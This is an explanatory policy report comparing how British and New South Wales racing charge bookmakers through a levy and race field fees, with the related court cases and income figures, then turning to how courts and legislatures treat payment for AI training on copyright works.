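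The 2017 Regulations required a review of the rate within seven years. The previous government carried it out by the deadline, and the present government announced its conclusions in March 2026 (UK Parliament, *Conclusion of the 2024 Horserace Betting Levy Review*, 2026). The government left the rate at 10 per cent because it wanted to give betting companies stability after recent changes to gambling taxes. It also refused to extend the levy to bets on overseas races, arguing that the levy and existing commercial deals already reflected the relationship between racing and betting in Great Britain. The HBLB still collects the levy, although DCMS said in 2017 that it intended to abolish the Board. Horseracing remains the only British sport with a levy of this kind.

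### The offence in New South Wales

Australian racing's old funding system depended on bettors using local operators. Under what the industry called the "Gentleman's Agreement", each state or territory collected fees and taxes only from the operators it licensed, even when the bets were on races held elsewhere. Some of this income went to local racing. But once customers could easily bet by phone or online with an operator in another state, the money often went to racing bodies in a different place from the race.

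The New South Wales government complained in 2006 that interstate operators were free riding on its races. The legislation that followed took effect in July 2008, and the High Court of Australia's *Betfair Pty Limited v Racing New South Wales* (2012) explains how it works. A bookmaker, totalisator or betting exchange commits an offence if it uses the state's race field information without approval or breaks the conditions of its approval. Using the information means publishing it or communicating it to anyone. The protected information includes the name or number of a horse due to run and the fact that a horse has dropped out.

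The offence applies to publication in Australia "or elsewhere", including on a website, so an operator cannot avoid it by putting its computers in another state. Other Australian states and territories passed similar laws. The legislation gave racing control over the same kind of facts that William Hill had been free to take from newspapers. Because the offence depended only on who used the information and where the race took place, the law did not need to classify a list of runners as a copyright work or a protected database.

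Racing New South Wales decides whether to grant approval for thoroughbred racing, and Harness Racing New South Wales does so for harness racing, in which horses pull light carts. Each could charge a fee up to a limit set by state regulations. For licensed Australian operators, the limit was 1.5 per cent of turnover on the relevant races, and both authorities charged the full amount. The first A$5 million of annual turnover on thoroughbreds and the first A$2.5 million on harness racing were exempt. The fees went directly to the authorities, which could sue for unpaid amounts.

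The regulations also prohibited the authorities from considering where in Australia an applicant had its head office or main place of business. This precaution mattered because the constitution requires trade between the states to be "absolutely free", which courts interpret as a ban on laws that burden interstate trade to protect local trade. Betfair and Sportsbet, two operators based outside the state, both argued that the fees broke this rule.

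### Why Betfair lost

Betfair ran Australia's only betting exchange from Tasmania. It generally charged its customers between 2 and 5 per cent of their net winnings. But the 1.5 per cent racing fee applied to the full amount staked by customers who had bet on a horse to win or be placed. The trial judge found that in the two financial years from 2007 to 2009, the fee equalled between 54 and 61 per cent of Betfair's commission on those races. TAB, the company with the monopoly on off-course totalisator betting in New South Wales, kept about 16 per cent of all stakes, so the same fee took less than a tenth of its commission.

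Betfair therefore argued that a uniform rate treated it unequally, and that the fee discouraged low margins and price competition and protected TAB. The trial judge agreed that the fee discriminated against Betfair, because it treated two businesses with very different margins alike. But he found no proof that it protected trade within New South Wales from interstate competition, and the Full Court of the Federal Court dismissed Betfair's appeal.

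The High Court also rejected the claim. The judges explained that the constitution protects interstate trade as a whole, not one trader's way of doing business. Betfair had chosen to charge a low commission. TAB was also not a clear example of local trade, because it belonged to a Melbourne-based group and did business across state borders.

An earlier case about beer bottles illustrates what Betfair would have had to prove. South Australia required a refund of 15 cents on non-refillable bottles and 4 cents on refillable ones. The Bond brewing companies brought beer into the state in non-refillable bottles, and the agreed facts showed that they could not get more than about 1 per cent of the market under this rule, even if they changed their bottles. Betfair had no comparable evidence. Its chief executive admitted that the fee had not cost the company any turnover or commission. The fee had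 not changed the odds, the commission rate, the marketing budget or the choice of races. By the end of the litigation, Betfair had dropped its claim that the fee would probably force it out of the market.

This evidence was enough to defeat the constitutional claim, but it is a poor guide to the fee's long-term effect. Betfair was trying to recover the money it had paid, so it had good reason to wait before changing its business. Its chief executive said it would consider how to respond only if it lost the case. The court also did not have to decide whether turnover was a sensible basis for charging, because Betfair had challenged the fees that the two authorities imposed but not the regulation that required them to use turnover.

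The fee was a much smaller part of TAB's costs than of Betfair's, but TAB was already paying racing in other ways. In August 2007, about 66 per cent of TAB's commission went on taxes, levies and payments under its agreement with the racing industry. Betfair was not a party to that agreement.

### Why Sportsbet lost

Sportsbet, a bookmaker in the Northern Territory, relied on a federal law that guarantees free trade between the Territory and the states. It focused on how some New South Wales operators avoided the cost of the new fees. Small bookmakers at local racecourses didn't have to pay because of the turnover allowances. TAB had to pay, but it argued with the racing authorities over whether the fees broke their earlier agreement, and it received money in a 2009 settlement.

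Sportsbet won at first. In *Sportsbet Pty Ltd v New South Wales* (2010), Justice Perram of the Federal Court of Australia, who also tried the Betfair case, declared Sportsbet's approvals invalid after examining the exemptions and subsidies. Five months later, the Full Court reversed that decision in *Racing New South Wales v Sportsbet Pty Ltd* (2010).

The High Court agreed with the Full Court in Sportsbet's case on the same day that it ruled against Betfair. According to the court's official summary, *Sportsbet Pty Ltd v State of New South Wales & Ors* (2012), every operator could use the allowances, wherever it was based, and an operator's location did not determine its turnover. The court also found that the settlement gave TAB no discriminatory advantage, as Mondaq's *High Court upholds constitutional validity of race fields fees* reports. The practical difference between small racecourse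 bookmakers and large online ones remained, but the law distinguished between operators by size. A scheme that exempted New South Wales bookmakers by name would have been much harder to defend.

### What an approval costs in 2026

The fee is now higher and depends on the quality of the racing. Under Racing NSW's *NSW Thoroughbred Race Field Information Use Approvals* (2026), from 1 July 2026 Australian operators pay 1 per cent on the first A$5 million of annual turnover, which was free under the original scheme. Above that, the rate for most bets is 2 per cent at standard meetings, 2.5 per cent at "premium" meetings and 3 per cent at "premier" meetings. A premium meeting has at least one race worth A$150,000 or more, and a premier meeting has one worth at least A$1 million. The rate is half a percentage point higher for bets paid out at totalisator-derived odds. Racing NSW's *Race Field Fees*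 also shows this difference.

Several rules decide how much of a bet counts towards the New South Wales fee. If a customer combines a race in Sydney with one in Melbourne, half the stake counts. Free and promotional bets count in full. A bookmaker that has taken too much money on one horse may reduce its risk by betting on the same horse with another operator. It can deduct that second stake only if the other operator also has approval from Racing NSW. The deduction avoids charging twice for the same risk, and the approval condition gives bookmakers a reason to deal with operators who pay the fee.

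Operators with at least A$5 million of turnover on the state's thoroughbreds must report the amount bet on each race, normally within 24 hours of the end of the meeting. Racing NSW can inspect their accounts and order an audit. If the audit finds that an operator underreported its fee by more than A$20,000 or 10 per cent of the fee, whichever is less, the operator pays for the audit.

Requiring bookmakers to get permission gives racing control over betting as well as money. Racing NSW can forbid a type of bet, suspend betting on a race and monitor transactions as they happen. It also requires bookmakers to accept bets up to a minimum limit at the odds they advertise, so that they cannot turn away customers who tend to win. The British levy gives the HBLB no similar control over what bookmakers sell. This gives bookmakers a reason to prefer a levy even if it costs them the same, since a supplier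 that controls permission can keep adding conditions.

### The same two businesses under both charges

A hypothetical bookmaker and betting exchange each handle 100 million in bets a year on the relevant races, in pounds under the British levy and in dollars under the New South Wales fee. The bookmaker keeps 10 per cent of the stakes, a gross profit of 10 million. The exchange keeps 2.5 per cent, or 2.5 million. The exchange's rate is close to Betfair's at the time of the trial. If a 1.5 per cent fee took between 54 and 61 per cent of Betfair's commission, the commission must have been about 2.5 to 2.8 per cent of the stakes.

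Under the British levy, the bookmaker pays 10 per cent of 9.5 million, or 950,000, and the exchange pays 10 per cent of 2 million, or 200,000. Under the original New South Wales fee, each pays 1.5 per cent of 95 million, or 1.425 million. The table gives these amounts and the 2026 fees, assuming that every bet is on one type of meeting and none uses totalisator odds.

| Charge | Amount the bookmaker pays | Share of bookmaker's gross profit | Amount the exchange pays | Share of exchange's commission |
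|---|---|---|---|---|
| British levy | 0.95 million | 9.5% | 0.2 million | 8% |
| NSW fee from 2008 | 1.425 million | 14% | 1.425 million | 57% |
| NSW fee in 2026, standard meetings | 1.95 million | 19.5% | 1.95 million | 78% |
| NSW fee in 2026, premium meetings | 2.425 million | 24% | 2.425 million | 97% |
| NSW fee in 2026, premier meetings | 2.9 million | 29% | 2.9 million | 116% |

After paying the British levy, the exchange would keep 92 per cent of its commission to cover wages, computers, tax and profit. After paying the New South Wales fee, it would keep 22 per cent at a standard meeting. At a premier meeting, the fee would exceed its commission, so each extra bet would increase its loss. The bookmaker would pay the same fee and still keep 71 per cent of its gross profit.

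Without the allowances, a turnover fee at rate t takes a share t/m of the gross profit of a business with margin m, so halving the margin doubles the share. The 10 per cent levy would be equivalent to a turnover fee of 1 per cent for this bookmaker but 0.25 per cent for the exchange, so no single turnover rate can match the levy for both.

An exchange can respond to the fee by raising its commission, promoting races in other states or subsidising New South Wales racing from more profitable business. Betfair evidently survived the first years of a fee that took more than half its commission. But its licence at the time capped the commission at 5 per cent of a customer's net winnings, and a higher commission would have weakened its main attraction, a better price. Even if no customer left, the exchange in this example would have to raise its commission by more than three-quarters, from 2.5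 to 4.45 per cent of stakes, to keep as much after the standard fee as it had before any fee.

The base also affects how hard ordinary bookmakers compete. Suppose the bookmaker in the example offers better odds, its margin falls to 5 per cent and its turnover doubles to 200 million. Its gross profit is still 10 million, so its British levy does not change. But its fee for standard meetings in New South Wales rises from 1.95 million to 3.95 million, leaving it 2 million worse off. A turnover fee therefore favours operators that take fewer bets at higher margins, which was the economic substance of Betfair's complaint.

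Racing still has a reasonable case for charging on turnover. Racing's costs do not fall when a bookmaker has an unlucky year or offers better odds to win customers from a rival. If a bookmaker halves its margin and the better odds attract no extra bets, its gross profit halves and its levy falls by more than half, although racing has supplied the same races. Under a turnover fee, racing's income would not change. Turnover is also easier to check, because an auditor needs to count only the stakes and not the winnings. Lord Wigg's aim in 1968 was to relieve small bookmakers, so a charge on turnover need not be meant to protect a large incumbent.

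The choice is therefore partly about who should bear commercial risk. Under a gross profit charge, racing's income varies with bookmakers' pricing and luck, whereas a turnover charge leaves that risk with the operators, and those with low margins are least able to absorb it. Gross profit is the better base if the purpose is to raise money without deciding which kind of betting business survives. Turnover is better if racing needs a predictable payment for every bet, but the rate has to be low enough for the lowest-margin operator that the legislature wants to keep in the market.

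### Consent in France and the United States

When France opened online betting to private companies in 2010, its Sports Code already gave federations and other organisers ownership of the right to exploit the events they staged. A new law specified that this right included consenting to bets. An online bookmaker that wants to offer bets on the French Open tennis tournament, for example, therefore needs a contract with the organiser. French organisers thus have a property right in their events, which Australian judges refused to give Victoria Park.

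The law bars the organiser from selling one bookmaker the exclusive right to take bets and from discriminating between licensed operators offering the same category of bet. The two sides negotiate the price, which must take account of the organiser's costs in detecting and preventing fraud. American leagues later made the same argument for an "integrity fee", but French law leaves the amount to a contract instead of setting a percentage. Horse racing is instead paid through the French levy whose approval in 2013 became the model for Britain's reform.

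In the United States, the Interstate Horseracing Act of 1978 gave racing a right of consent over bets placed in one state on a race in another, forty years before the basketball and baseball leagues asked for a share of betting. The betting operator needs the consent of the racetrack, the racing commission in the track's state and the commission in the state where the operator accepts the bet. Before the track can consent, it must have a written agreement with the group that represents the owners and trainers who race there. The Act sets no fee. The parties agree a price in the contract, and the owners and trainers can bargain for a share because they can block the deal.

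The Act also protects racetracks that do not supply the race but may lose customers who can bet on a better one at a betting office. The office must get the approval of every operating track within 60 miles or, if there is none, of the nearest one in a neighbouring state. If an operator accepts bets without the required consents, the host state, the racetrack and the owners' and trainers' group can sue for the share they would have received if the customer had bet at the track.

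This arrangement gives the people who supply the horses a direct say, which owners and trainers do not have under the British levy. But it also lets a disagreement among a few parties block a bet that everyone else wants to allow. The British system avoids that risk because bookmakers can take bets without asking anyone in racing, and the HBLB collects its percentage afterwards.

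## What the betting payments achieved, and who escaped them

The 2017 reform quickly brought British racing more money. In 2017-18, the first year offshore firms had to pay, the levy raised £94 million, more than officials had estimated from the 2015-16 market. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*, a minister credits the reform with reversing a steady decline. That is a fair conclusion, because income rose when firms that had owed nothing began to owe 10 per cent of their profits. The effect of the extra money on racing is much less certain, and some operators still pay nothing.

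### Levy income after inflation

The levy raised £108.9 million in 2024-25 (Horserace Betting Levy Board, *HBLB Annual Report & Accounts 2024/25 Records Further Increase in Levy Yield*, 2025). The Board expected about £110 million for 2025-26, which would be the highest total since the reform (*Levy Yield of Around £110m Expected For 2025/26*, 2026). The audited figure for 2007-08 was higher, at £115.3 million, and prices have risen by about 64 per cent since then. The table converts each year's income to 2024 prices, using the consumer price index for the calendar year in which the levy year began. The index figures come from FRED's *Consumer Price Indices (CPIs, HICPs), COICOP 1999* and Royal London's *Consumer prices index (CPI) table*.

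| Levy year | Income | Income in 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2007-08 | £115.3 million | £189 million |
| 2008-09 | £91.6 million | £145 million |
| 2017-18 | £94 million | £122 million |
| 2021-22 | £97 million | £116 million |
| 2022-23 | £100 million | £110 million |
| 2023-24 | £105 million | £108 million |
| 2024-25 | £109 million | £109 million |

After inflation, income in 2024-25 was 42 per cent lower than in 2007-08 and about a tenth lower than in the first year of the reformed levy. The comparison with 2007-08 is a little unfair, because a few customers who bet very large sums increased bookmakers' profits that year. The Horserace Betting Levy Board calculated in *Levy Yield Falls By 8%* (2009) that, without them, income would have dropped by only 8 per cent the following year. That implies an underlying figure of about £100 million for 2007-08, or £163 million in 2024 prices,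 which is still about 50 per cent more than the levy raises now.

Income also varies from year to year, even when the rate stays at 10 per cent. It fell to £84 million in 2018-19 and recovered to £98 million in 2019-20. The minister Ian Murray defended this variation in a parliamentary answer, *Horse Racing* (2025), arguing that a charge on profits shares the risk of race results between betting and racing.

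### More income from less betting

Bettors staked 19 per cent less on the average British race in 2025-26 than in 2021-22, but levy income rose by about 13 per cent. The levy depends on bookmakers' gross profit, so racing gains when they keep more of each pound staked. If the number of races stayed the same, these figures imply that bookmakers' average margin rose by about two-fifths.

The Racing Post comment article *time is running out for British racing to halt its precipitous decline* attributes the rise in margins to shorter odds and fewer special offers. The levy was therefore benefiting from a worse deal for bettors. In an update reported in the Racing Post's *Levy yield for 2023-24 set to rise to more than £100 million*, the HBLB described gross profit as "currently compensating for turnover reductions" and warned that this might not last.

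Tax Policy Associates' *IPPR report on increasing gambling tax* (2025) gives the example of a gambling company that takes £1 million in stakes and keeps £150,000 as gross profit. When the company worsens its odds to recover the cost of a tax rise, stakes fall to £625,000 but gross profit rises to £240,000. On these figures, a 10 per cent levy on gross profit, with no allowance, would rise from £15,000 to £24,000, while a 1.5 per cent fee on turnover would fall from £15,000 to £9,375. The example is deliberately simple, and its result depends on how bettors respond. If enough of them left, gross profit and the levy would fall too.

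A government that watched only levy income would have seen steady growth in years when racing was losing a fifth of the betting on each race.

### How much became prize money

The HBLB allocated £66.9 million to prize money for 2024, about 61 per cent of the levy it collected in 2024-25. Another £19.4 million paid for regulation and integrity, including measures against cheating. Veterinary research received £2.3 million, and £7.9 million went to other purposes such as staff training, promotion and finding new uses for retired racehorses.

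Total prize money in Britain reached a record £194.7 million in 2025, according to the Racing Post's *British racing report 2025*. The HBLB contributed £72.7 million, or 37 per cent. In 2006 it contributed £62.5 million of £104 million, or 60 per cent. Its 2006 contribution would be worth about £105 million in 2024 prices, so the levy does not explain why total prize money has grown faster than inflation. Murray described the levy as a small part of racing's income compared with what bookmakers pay for media rights, what spectators spend and what owners and trainers put in.

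Those other contributors can partly make up for a fall in the levy. In 2007 the HBLB's contribution to prize money fell by £8.7 million, but the total fell by only £5.4 million because racecourses, owners, sponsors and a separate development fund paid more, according to the British Horseracing Authority's *British Racing Posts Further Strong Figures in 2007* (2008). Racecourses might also use a larger levy as a reason to pay less themselves, but in 2025 racecourses, owners and the HBLB all increased their contributions.

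Unpredictable income also makes commitments risky. In April 2008 the Horserace Betting Levy Board (2008) expected income of at least £110 million for the year just ended and raised prize money immediately. It planned to provide at least £65 million a year from 2009 to 2011. Income then fell to £91.6 million. The Board has since built up reserves, which stood at £58.7 million in its 2024-25 accounts against a target of £25 million to £35 million. It plans to spend £77.1 million on prize money in 2026.

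Record prize money has not stopped the number of horses from falling. Britain had 21,728 in training in 2025, 2.3 per cent fewer than the year before, and the British Horseracing Authority's modelling predicts that the number of runners will fall by 6 to 7 per cent between 2024 and 2027. Attendance rose, passing five million for the first time since 2019. There might have been even fewer horses without the levy, so the decline does not prove that it failed. No study appears to have estimated how many horses or races the levy sustains.

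### Australia after the 2012 ruling, and France

Racing NSW held more than A$100 million in race field fees while it waited for the High Court's decision, according to *Betfair the biggest loser following the High Court's ruling*. It had collected the money in less than four years, an average of at least A$25 million a year. Peter V'Landys, the authority's chief executive, said payments would begin within about a week, starting with higher prize money. Racing NSW also planned a A$150 million redevelopment of Randwick racecourse and a A$24 million upgrade at Rosehill.

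Part of the increase in prize money was for strappers, the stable workers who look after the horses and are among the lowest paid in the sport. V'Landys had promised them a percentage if Racing NSW won. Without such a rule, strappers benefit from a larger prize only if the owner or trainer chooses to share it.

These announcements came from the winning side and do not show how much prize money would have grown without the fee. The ruling strengthened the bargaining position of other racing authorities. Racing Victoria was charging operators on gross revenue under an agreement that was about to expire, and its chief executive said the board would now reconsider the fee. Betfair did not get its fees back, and the New South Wales rates have since risen.

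A sport with regular betting income can still struggle to cover its costs. Harness Racing Victoria gets most of its revenue from betting, according to *HRV Annual Report 2024-2025*, yet it needed A$13.4 million from the state government to finish the year with a surplus of A$1.4 million. It also cut staff, reduced prize money and saved more than A$12 million on its operations. Its difficulties are weak evidence about race field fees in particular, because its betting income comes from several kinds of payment and its costs were a large part of the problem.

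It is harder to establish how much the French right raises. France has no single body like the HBLB to collect the money, so a total for football or tennis would have to combine many separate contracts. It is also unclear whether small sports earn enough to justify the cost of negotiating.

### Taxes, affordability checks and lost sponsors

British bookmakers pay a tax and the levy on racing bets. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that the combined rate was 25 per cent, with part going to the Treasury and part to racing. The levy rate has not changed since 2017, so a change in the levy cannot explain why betting fell after 2022, but several other things did change.

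Bookmakers began checking whether customers could afford their losses. The Racehorse Owners Association (ROA) blames these affordability checks for a £1.6 billion fall in online betting on racing over two years. But the HBLB named the checks as one of several reasons, according to the Racing Post's *Levy Board reports 20 per cent decline in betting turnover*. Richard Wayman of the British Horseracing Authority argued that bookmakers had especially lost big-spending customers. Betting in 2025 fits this explanation. Average turnover rose by 1.1 per cent at the most important fixtures, which attract many people making small bets, and fell by 8.1 per cent at ordinary ones.

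But the average number of runners per race also rose at the important fixtures and fell at the ordinary ones. Races with few runners offer bettors less choice, so smaller fields could have produced some of the same pattern. Shorter odds may also have driven customers away. No study seems to separate these causes, and the evidence doesn't establish the owners' claim that the checks account for the whole £1.6 billion.

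Taxes on other kinds of gambling affect racing indirectly, because the same companies often take racing bets too. The website Circlo reported that the duty on online casino games would rise from 21 to 40 per cent in April 2026. *Bookmaker Sponsorship of British Racing Falls 17%* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a count of race titles in which bookmakers sponsored 17 per cent fewer British races that year, and bet365 sponsored 77 per cent fewer. The cuts deepened after the duty rose, which suggests that tax played a part. But other online operators faced the same rate and did not all cut as sharply as bet365, so the companies' own decisions mattered too. The levy figures do not include this lost sponsorship. A bookmaker under pressure can stop sponsoring races but must still pay the levy.

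In October 2026 the government also announced that it would raise the duty on betting-shop gaming machines from 20 to 25 per cent. The Irish Field's *British betting shops hit with Budget tax hike* (2026) quotes Brant Dunshea, chief executive of the British Horseracing Authority, predicting a "devastating impact" on racing. Shops get about half their revenue from machines, so a higher tax on machines may close shops that also take bets on horses. Evans's *MGD hike puts £92 million of horseracing income at risk* (2026) reports that the consultancy Regulus Partners had forecast a £92 million loss to racing and the closure of about 4,000 shops. That forecast assumed a rise to 40 per cent, four times the increase the government chose.

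### Unlicensed bookmakers

Betting sites that take British customers without a licence pay nothing to racing, and the regulator cannot punish them by revoking a licence. Estimates of their growth differ enormously.

The International Federation of Horseracing Authorities studied traffic to 74 licensed and 227 unlicensed betting sites (Evans, 2026, *Illegal betting website traffic surges 19-fold in Britain since 2021 says IFHA*). In the first seven months of 2026, the unlicensed sites received 19.4 visits for every 100 to the licensed ones, up from about one per 100 in late 2021. That was about 16 per cent of all visits in the sample. The consultancy H2 Gambling Capital estimated that illegal stakes on all kinds of gambling had more than tripled since 2019 and doubled in two years (*UK Offshore Gambling Market Reaches Stakes of £16.6bn in 2025*, 2026).

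The Gambling Commission, which regulates the British market, found no sustained growth in visits to illegal sites or in time spent on them between May 2024 and July 2025. It estimated from web traffic that British consumers had used around 1,000 of these sites. The Commission studied a shorter period and a different set of sites from the racing federation, so some of the growth the federation found may have occurred outside that period. H2's estimate is harder to reconcile with the Commission's findings, although visits and stakes measure different things. Livesley (2026), in *Illegal gambling*, acknowledged on the Commission's behalf that traffic estimates have margins of error.

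Each side also has a reason to prefer its own figures. Racing and the bookmakers cite growth in illegal betting to argue against stricter checks, while the regulator is responsible for suppressing illegal betting. In November 2026 the Commission published its first survey estimate of how many people use illegal sites, which Tupikova (2026) describes in *Gambling Commission Illegal Gambling Index Sets First Baseline*. Establishing a trend will take further surveys, and a count of users does not measure how much they bet.

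The levy may lose less to illegal betting than the amounts staked suggest. The Betting and Gaming Council, the bookmakers' trade body, predicted that bettors would stake £500 million with illegal operators during the 2026-27 jump racing season. Tupikova (2026) pointed out in *BGC Black Market Jump Racing Estimate Comes Without a Method* that the council's announcement did not explain how it reached the figure. Suppose the figure is right and all those bets would otherwise have gone to licensed bookmakers with a margin of 9 per cent. The bookmakers would have made £45 million in gross profit and paid at most £4.5 million in levy, about 4 per cent of the levy's annual income. The loss would matter more if illegal sites kept growing, or if they attracted the customers who bet most.

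American racing has the same problem with offshore sites. As Angst explains in *Court Protects Licensed Wagering, More Battles Expected*, these sites can offer higher payouts or rebates because, unlike licensed betting outlets, they don't return a percentage of stakes to racetracks and prize money. In November 2025 a federal court in California ordered one such site, BUSR, to pay $3.64 million to two racetrack companies. BUSR never appeared in court, and nobody expected it to pay soon.

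### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets customers trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A contract on a horse winning the Kentucky Derby works much like a bet on a betting exchange. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal financial regulator, oversees these markets, so they can offer sports contracts without becoming licensed betting outlets. The racing industry fears that they will attract bettors without paying the usual percentage to tracks and prize money.

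Prediction markets took only small amounts in bets on racing in 2025. Tom Chignell, an integrity consultant for the Hong Kong Jockey Club, said that one site had taken $1.2 million on that year's Triple Crown, the three most famous American races for three-year-old horses. He also said that a single prediction market had taken $126 million in bets on all subjects in 36 hours in June, so these sites could take far more bets on racing if customers wanted it. FanDuel and DraftKings, which both run licensed betting on American racing, were also planning to open prediction markets, but FanDuel did not list horse racing among the sports it would offer.

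Licensed betting on American racing has not collapsed since then. Pilling (2026) reports in *US horse racing wagers jump by 10% in October* that it rose 10 per cent in October 2026 from a year earlier, to $958.7 million. A single month is weak evidence, because the date of one large meeting can change the total.

Racetracks hope to use the consent requirement in the Interstate Horseracing Act against businesses that take bets without paying. The BUSR judgment gives them only limited help against prediction markets, because the court heard no defence. BUSR was also an offshore betting site, whereas a prediction market can argue that it sells financial contracts under federal supervision. A racetrack that sued a prediction market would first have to persuade a court that such a contract is a bet.

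## Choosing the legal ground for an AI payment

An American racetrack can demand money from a prediction market only if a court accepts that the market's contracts are bets. Creators have a similar problem. Copyright lets them charge for AI training only where training involves copying that the law forbids, and judges disagree about when it does. A legislature that wants developers to pay can rely on existing copyright law, allow training unless the owner objects, create a new right to license training, or require payment without letting owners refuse the use of their work. The choice determines who can withhold a work, and it can also determine whether a developer can avoid paying by training its model in another country.

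### What American judges have allowed

American copyright law has a defence called fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In 2025 trial judges began to decide how the defence applies to AI training.

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on the training and on the two ways Anthropic had acquired the books. He held that training was fair use, because the model learned from the books to produce new text and the authors did not allege that it gave customers copies of their work.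 He held that scanning purchased books was also fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books before lawyers' fees. That figure is a poor guide to the price of training. American law sets damages of between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so a trial could have cost Anthropic from about $360 million to more than $70 billion. The settlement covered past acts and gave the company no licence for future training. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could buy a second-hand copy of a novel, scan it and train on it without owing the novelist any money.

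Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v Meta*, a similar case brought by thirteen authors. Chhabria also found fair use, but mainly because the authors had produced no useful evidence that Meta's models reduced their sales. He thought such evidence could defeat a fair use defence in many cases, since a model can fill a market with competing books even if none of them copies the claimant's. Alsup had dismissed this concern, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would create too many competing writers. The disagreement matters more to creators than the two results, because their main grievance is that AI displaces their work, and later claimants can bring better evidence of this.

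Neither judge accepted that authors suffer a relevant loss when a developer trains on their books without buying a licence. Chhabria explained that the argument was circular, because the fee is lost only if the law already requires permission. Chief Justice Latham had made the same objection in 1937 to Victoria Park's claim to "quasi-property" in its races.

A legal publisher did better in *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*. Ross had used the publisher's summaries of points of law to train a rival legal search tool, and Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected its fair use defence in February 2025. Ross appealed. The ruling suggests that a rightsholder has a better chance against a direct competitor, but it is a limited guide to cases about chatbots because Ross's tool did not generate text.

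Trial judges made these decisions, which do not bind other trial judges. According to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*, a law firm's commentary on events in July 2026, the scope of fair use in AI training was still highly contested in American courts. Authors there could not count on being paid for training, though developers that used pirated copies had good reason to settle.

### Whether a model contains copies

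The picture library Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, in London. Pinsent Masons explains that a claim over copying during training can succeed only if the copying took place in the UK. Getty dropped its training claim because of problems with the evidence and relied on secondary infringement, which covers dealing in unlawful copies made by someone else. In November 2025 the High Court held that such a claim requires the model to store or reproduce the works, and found that Stable Diffusion's weights did neither.

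A developer that trains its models abroad and sells to British customers is therefore in much the same position as an offshore bookmaker before 2017. It earns money in Britain from work made there, but the legal charge depends on what it does elsewhere.

A week later, a regional court in Munich reached a different conclusion about a language model. GEMA, the German music collecting society (a body that licenses works for many rightsholders and shares out the income), had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT reproduced them almost word for word in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself a form of copying. In the court's view, the German copyright exception for computer analysis covered copies made to analyse a work, but not a copy that remained in the model's weights.

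The two judgments can be reconciled on their facts. In Getty's case, the court found that the image model did not store the pictures, whereas GEMA could show that a model reproduced the lyrics. But memorised text is a weak basis for a general payment. It helps the owners of famous songs, which appear many times in the training data, but does little for a writer whose book affected the weights without leaving a recognisable passage. A developer can also reduce its liability by preventing memorisation, without paying anyone for training.

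In *Kneschke v LAION*, a photographer sued LAION, a German non-profit that compiles lists of captioned images for AI training. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from an agency's website to check that it matched its caption. A Hamburg court ruled in 2024 that an exception for scientific research covered the download, and an appeal court agreed in December 2025. The agency's terms banned automated copying, but the appeal judges held that a ban written in ordinary language was not in the machine-readable form the law required.

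In 2025, in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian court asked the European Court of Justice whether training a chatbot involves copying that needs permission, and whether the chatbot's answers about a publisher's articles do. The European court can settle these questions for the whole EU.

### Training allowed unless the owner objects

The text and data mining exceptions in the German cases come from a 2019 EU directive. They let people copy works for computer analysis without the rightsholder's permission. There is one for scientific research and a broader one that commercial developers can use. A rightsholder can opt out of the broader exception by declaring that nobody may use the work this way.

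*Win-Win* (Senftleben, 2025) explains how the EU's AI Act builds on this system. The Act confirms that the directive's rules apply to AI training and extends them to models trained outside the EU. A developer that ignored European opt-outs cannot lawfully sell its model in the EU, even if it did all the training in California. This avoids the difficulty that Getty met in London, because the duty, like the reformed British levy, depends on where the customer is. Developers must also disclose what kinds of material they used.

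But an opt-out only gives creators the power to object. Suppose 1,000 photographers put their work online and 900 don't opt out. A developer may copy those 900 collections for free, and it owes the other 100 photographers nothing if it leaves out their work. A photographer who opts out earns money only if the developer wants those particular pictures enough to ask for a licence, and most developers can find substitutes.

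Opting out is also hard in practice. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, but *Consent and Compensation* (Pasquale and Sun, 2024) reports that many AI companies have ignored these files. A photographer also cannot add one to someone else's website that has reposted the picture. News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade body, told the Australian prime minister that experience in the EU shows opt-outs do not work in practice. The publishers have an interest in saying so, but the Hamburg judgment gives them some support, because the court did not count the agency's objection even though it was plainly stated.

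The case for an exception is strongest where each work is worth very little and finding its owner would cost more than any sensible fee. Fees for such works would mostly go to administration. Owners of scarcer material can still sell access to it, as a sports league does with its fast data feed. According to The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026), the existing licences between AI companies and suppliers such as HarperCollins and the Associated Press involve content behind paywalls or similar barriers.

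In late 2024 the British government's preferred plan was to follow the EU and let developers train on copyright works unless the owner opted out. Its consultation attracted 11,520 responses, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) records that the great majority of the creative industries rejected the plan. By March 2026 the government no longer preferred it, a change that a committee chair welcomed in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026). Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. In August the government replied that it was reviewing transparency and would not change copyright law until it was confident that a change would work for both the creative and AI industries. British creators have therefore kept their full right to refuse, but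 after the Getty case that right is hard to enforce against a model trained abroad.

### A new right to license training

A legislature could remove the uncertainty by requiring developers to get permission to train. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose a "learnright", an exclusive right to license AI training. Copyright holders would have this right in addition to their existing ones. Training without a licence would infringe it, so courts would no longer need to decide whether training is fair use or whether the weights contain a copy.

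Their main justification is that AI systems process works far faster and more cheaply than people do. Copyright law developed around human readers, who learn from books slowly and may write a few themselves. Pasquale and colleagues argue that the present rules often treat machines that process texts more generously than people who engage with them. They also point to losses that ordinary copyright does not cover. A news publisher loses advertising income when a chatbot paraphrases its reports, and an artist with a distinctive style may lose commissions to cheap imitations that copy no single picture.

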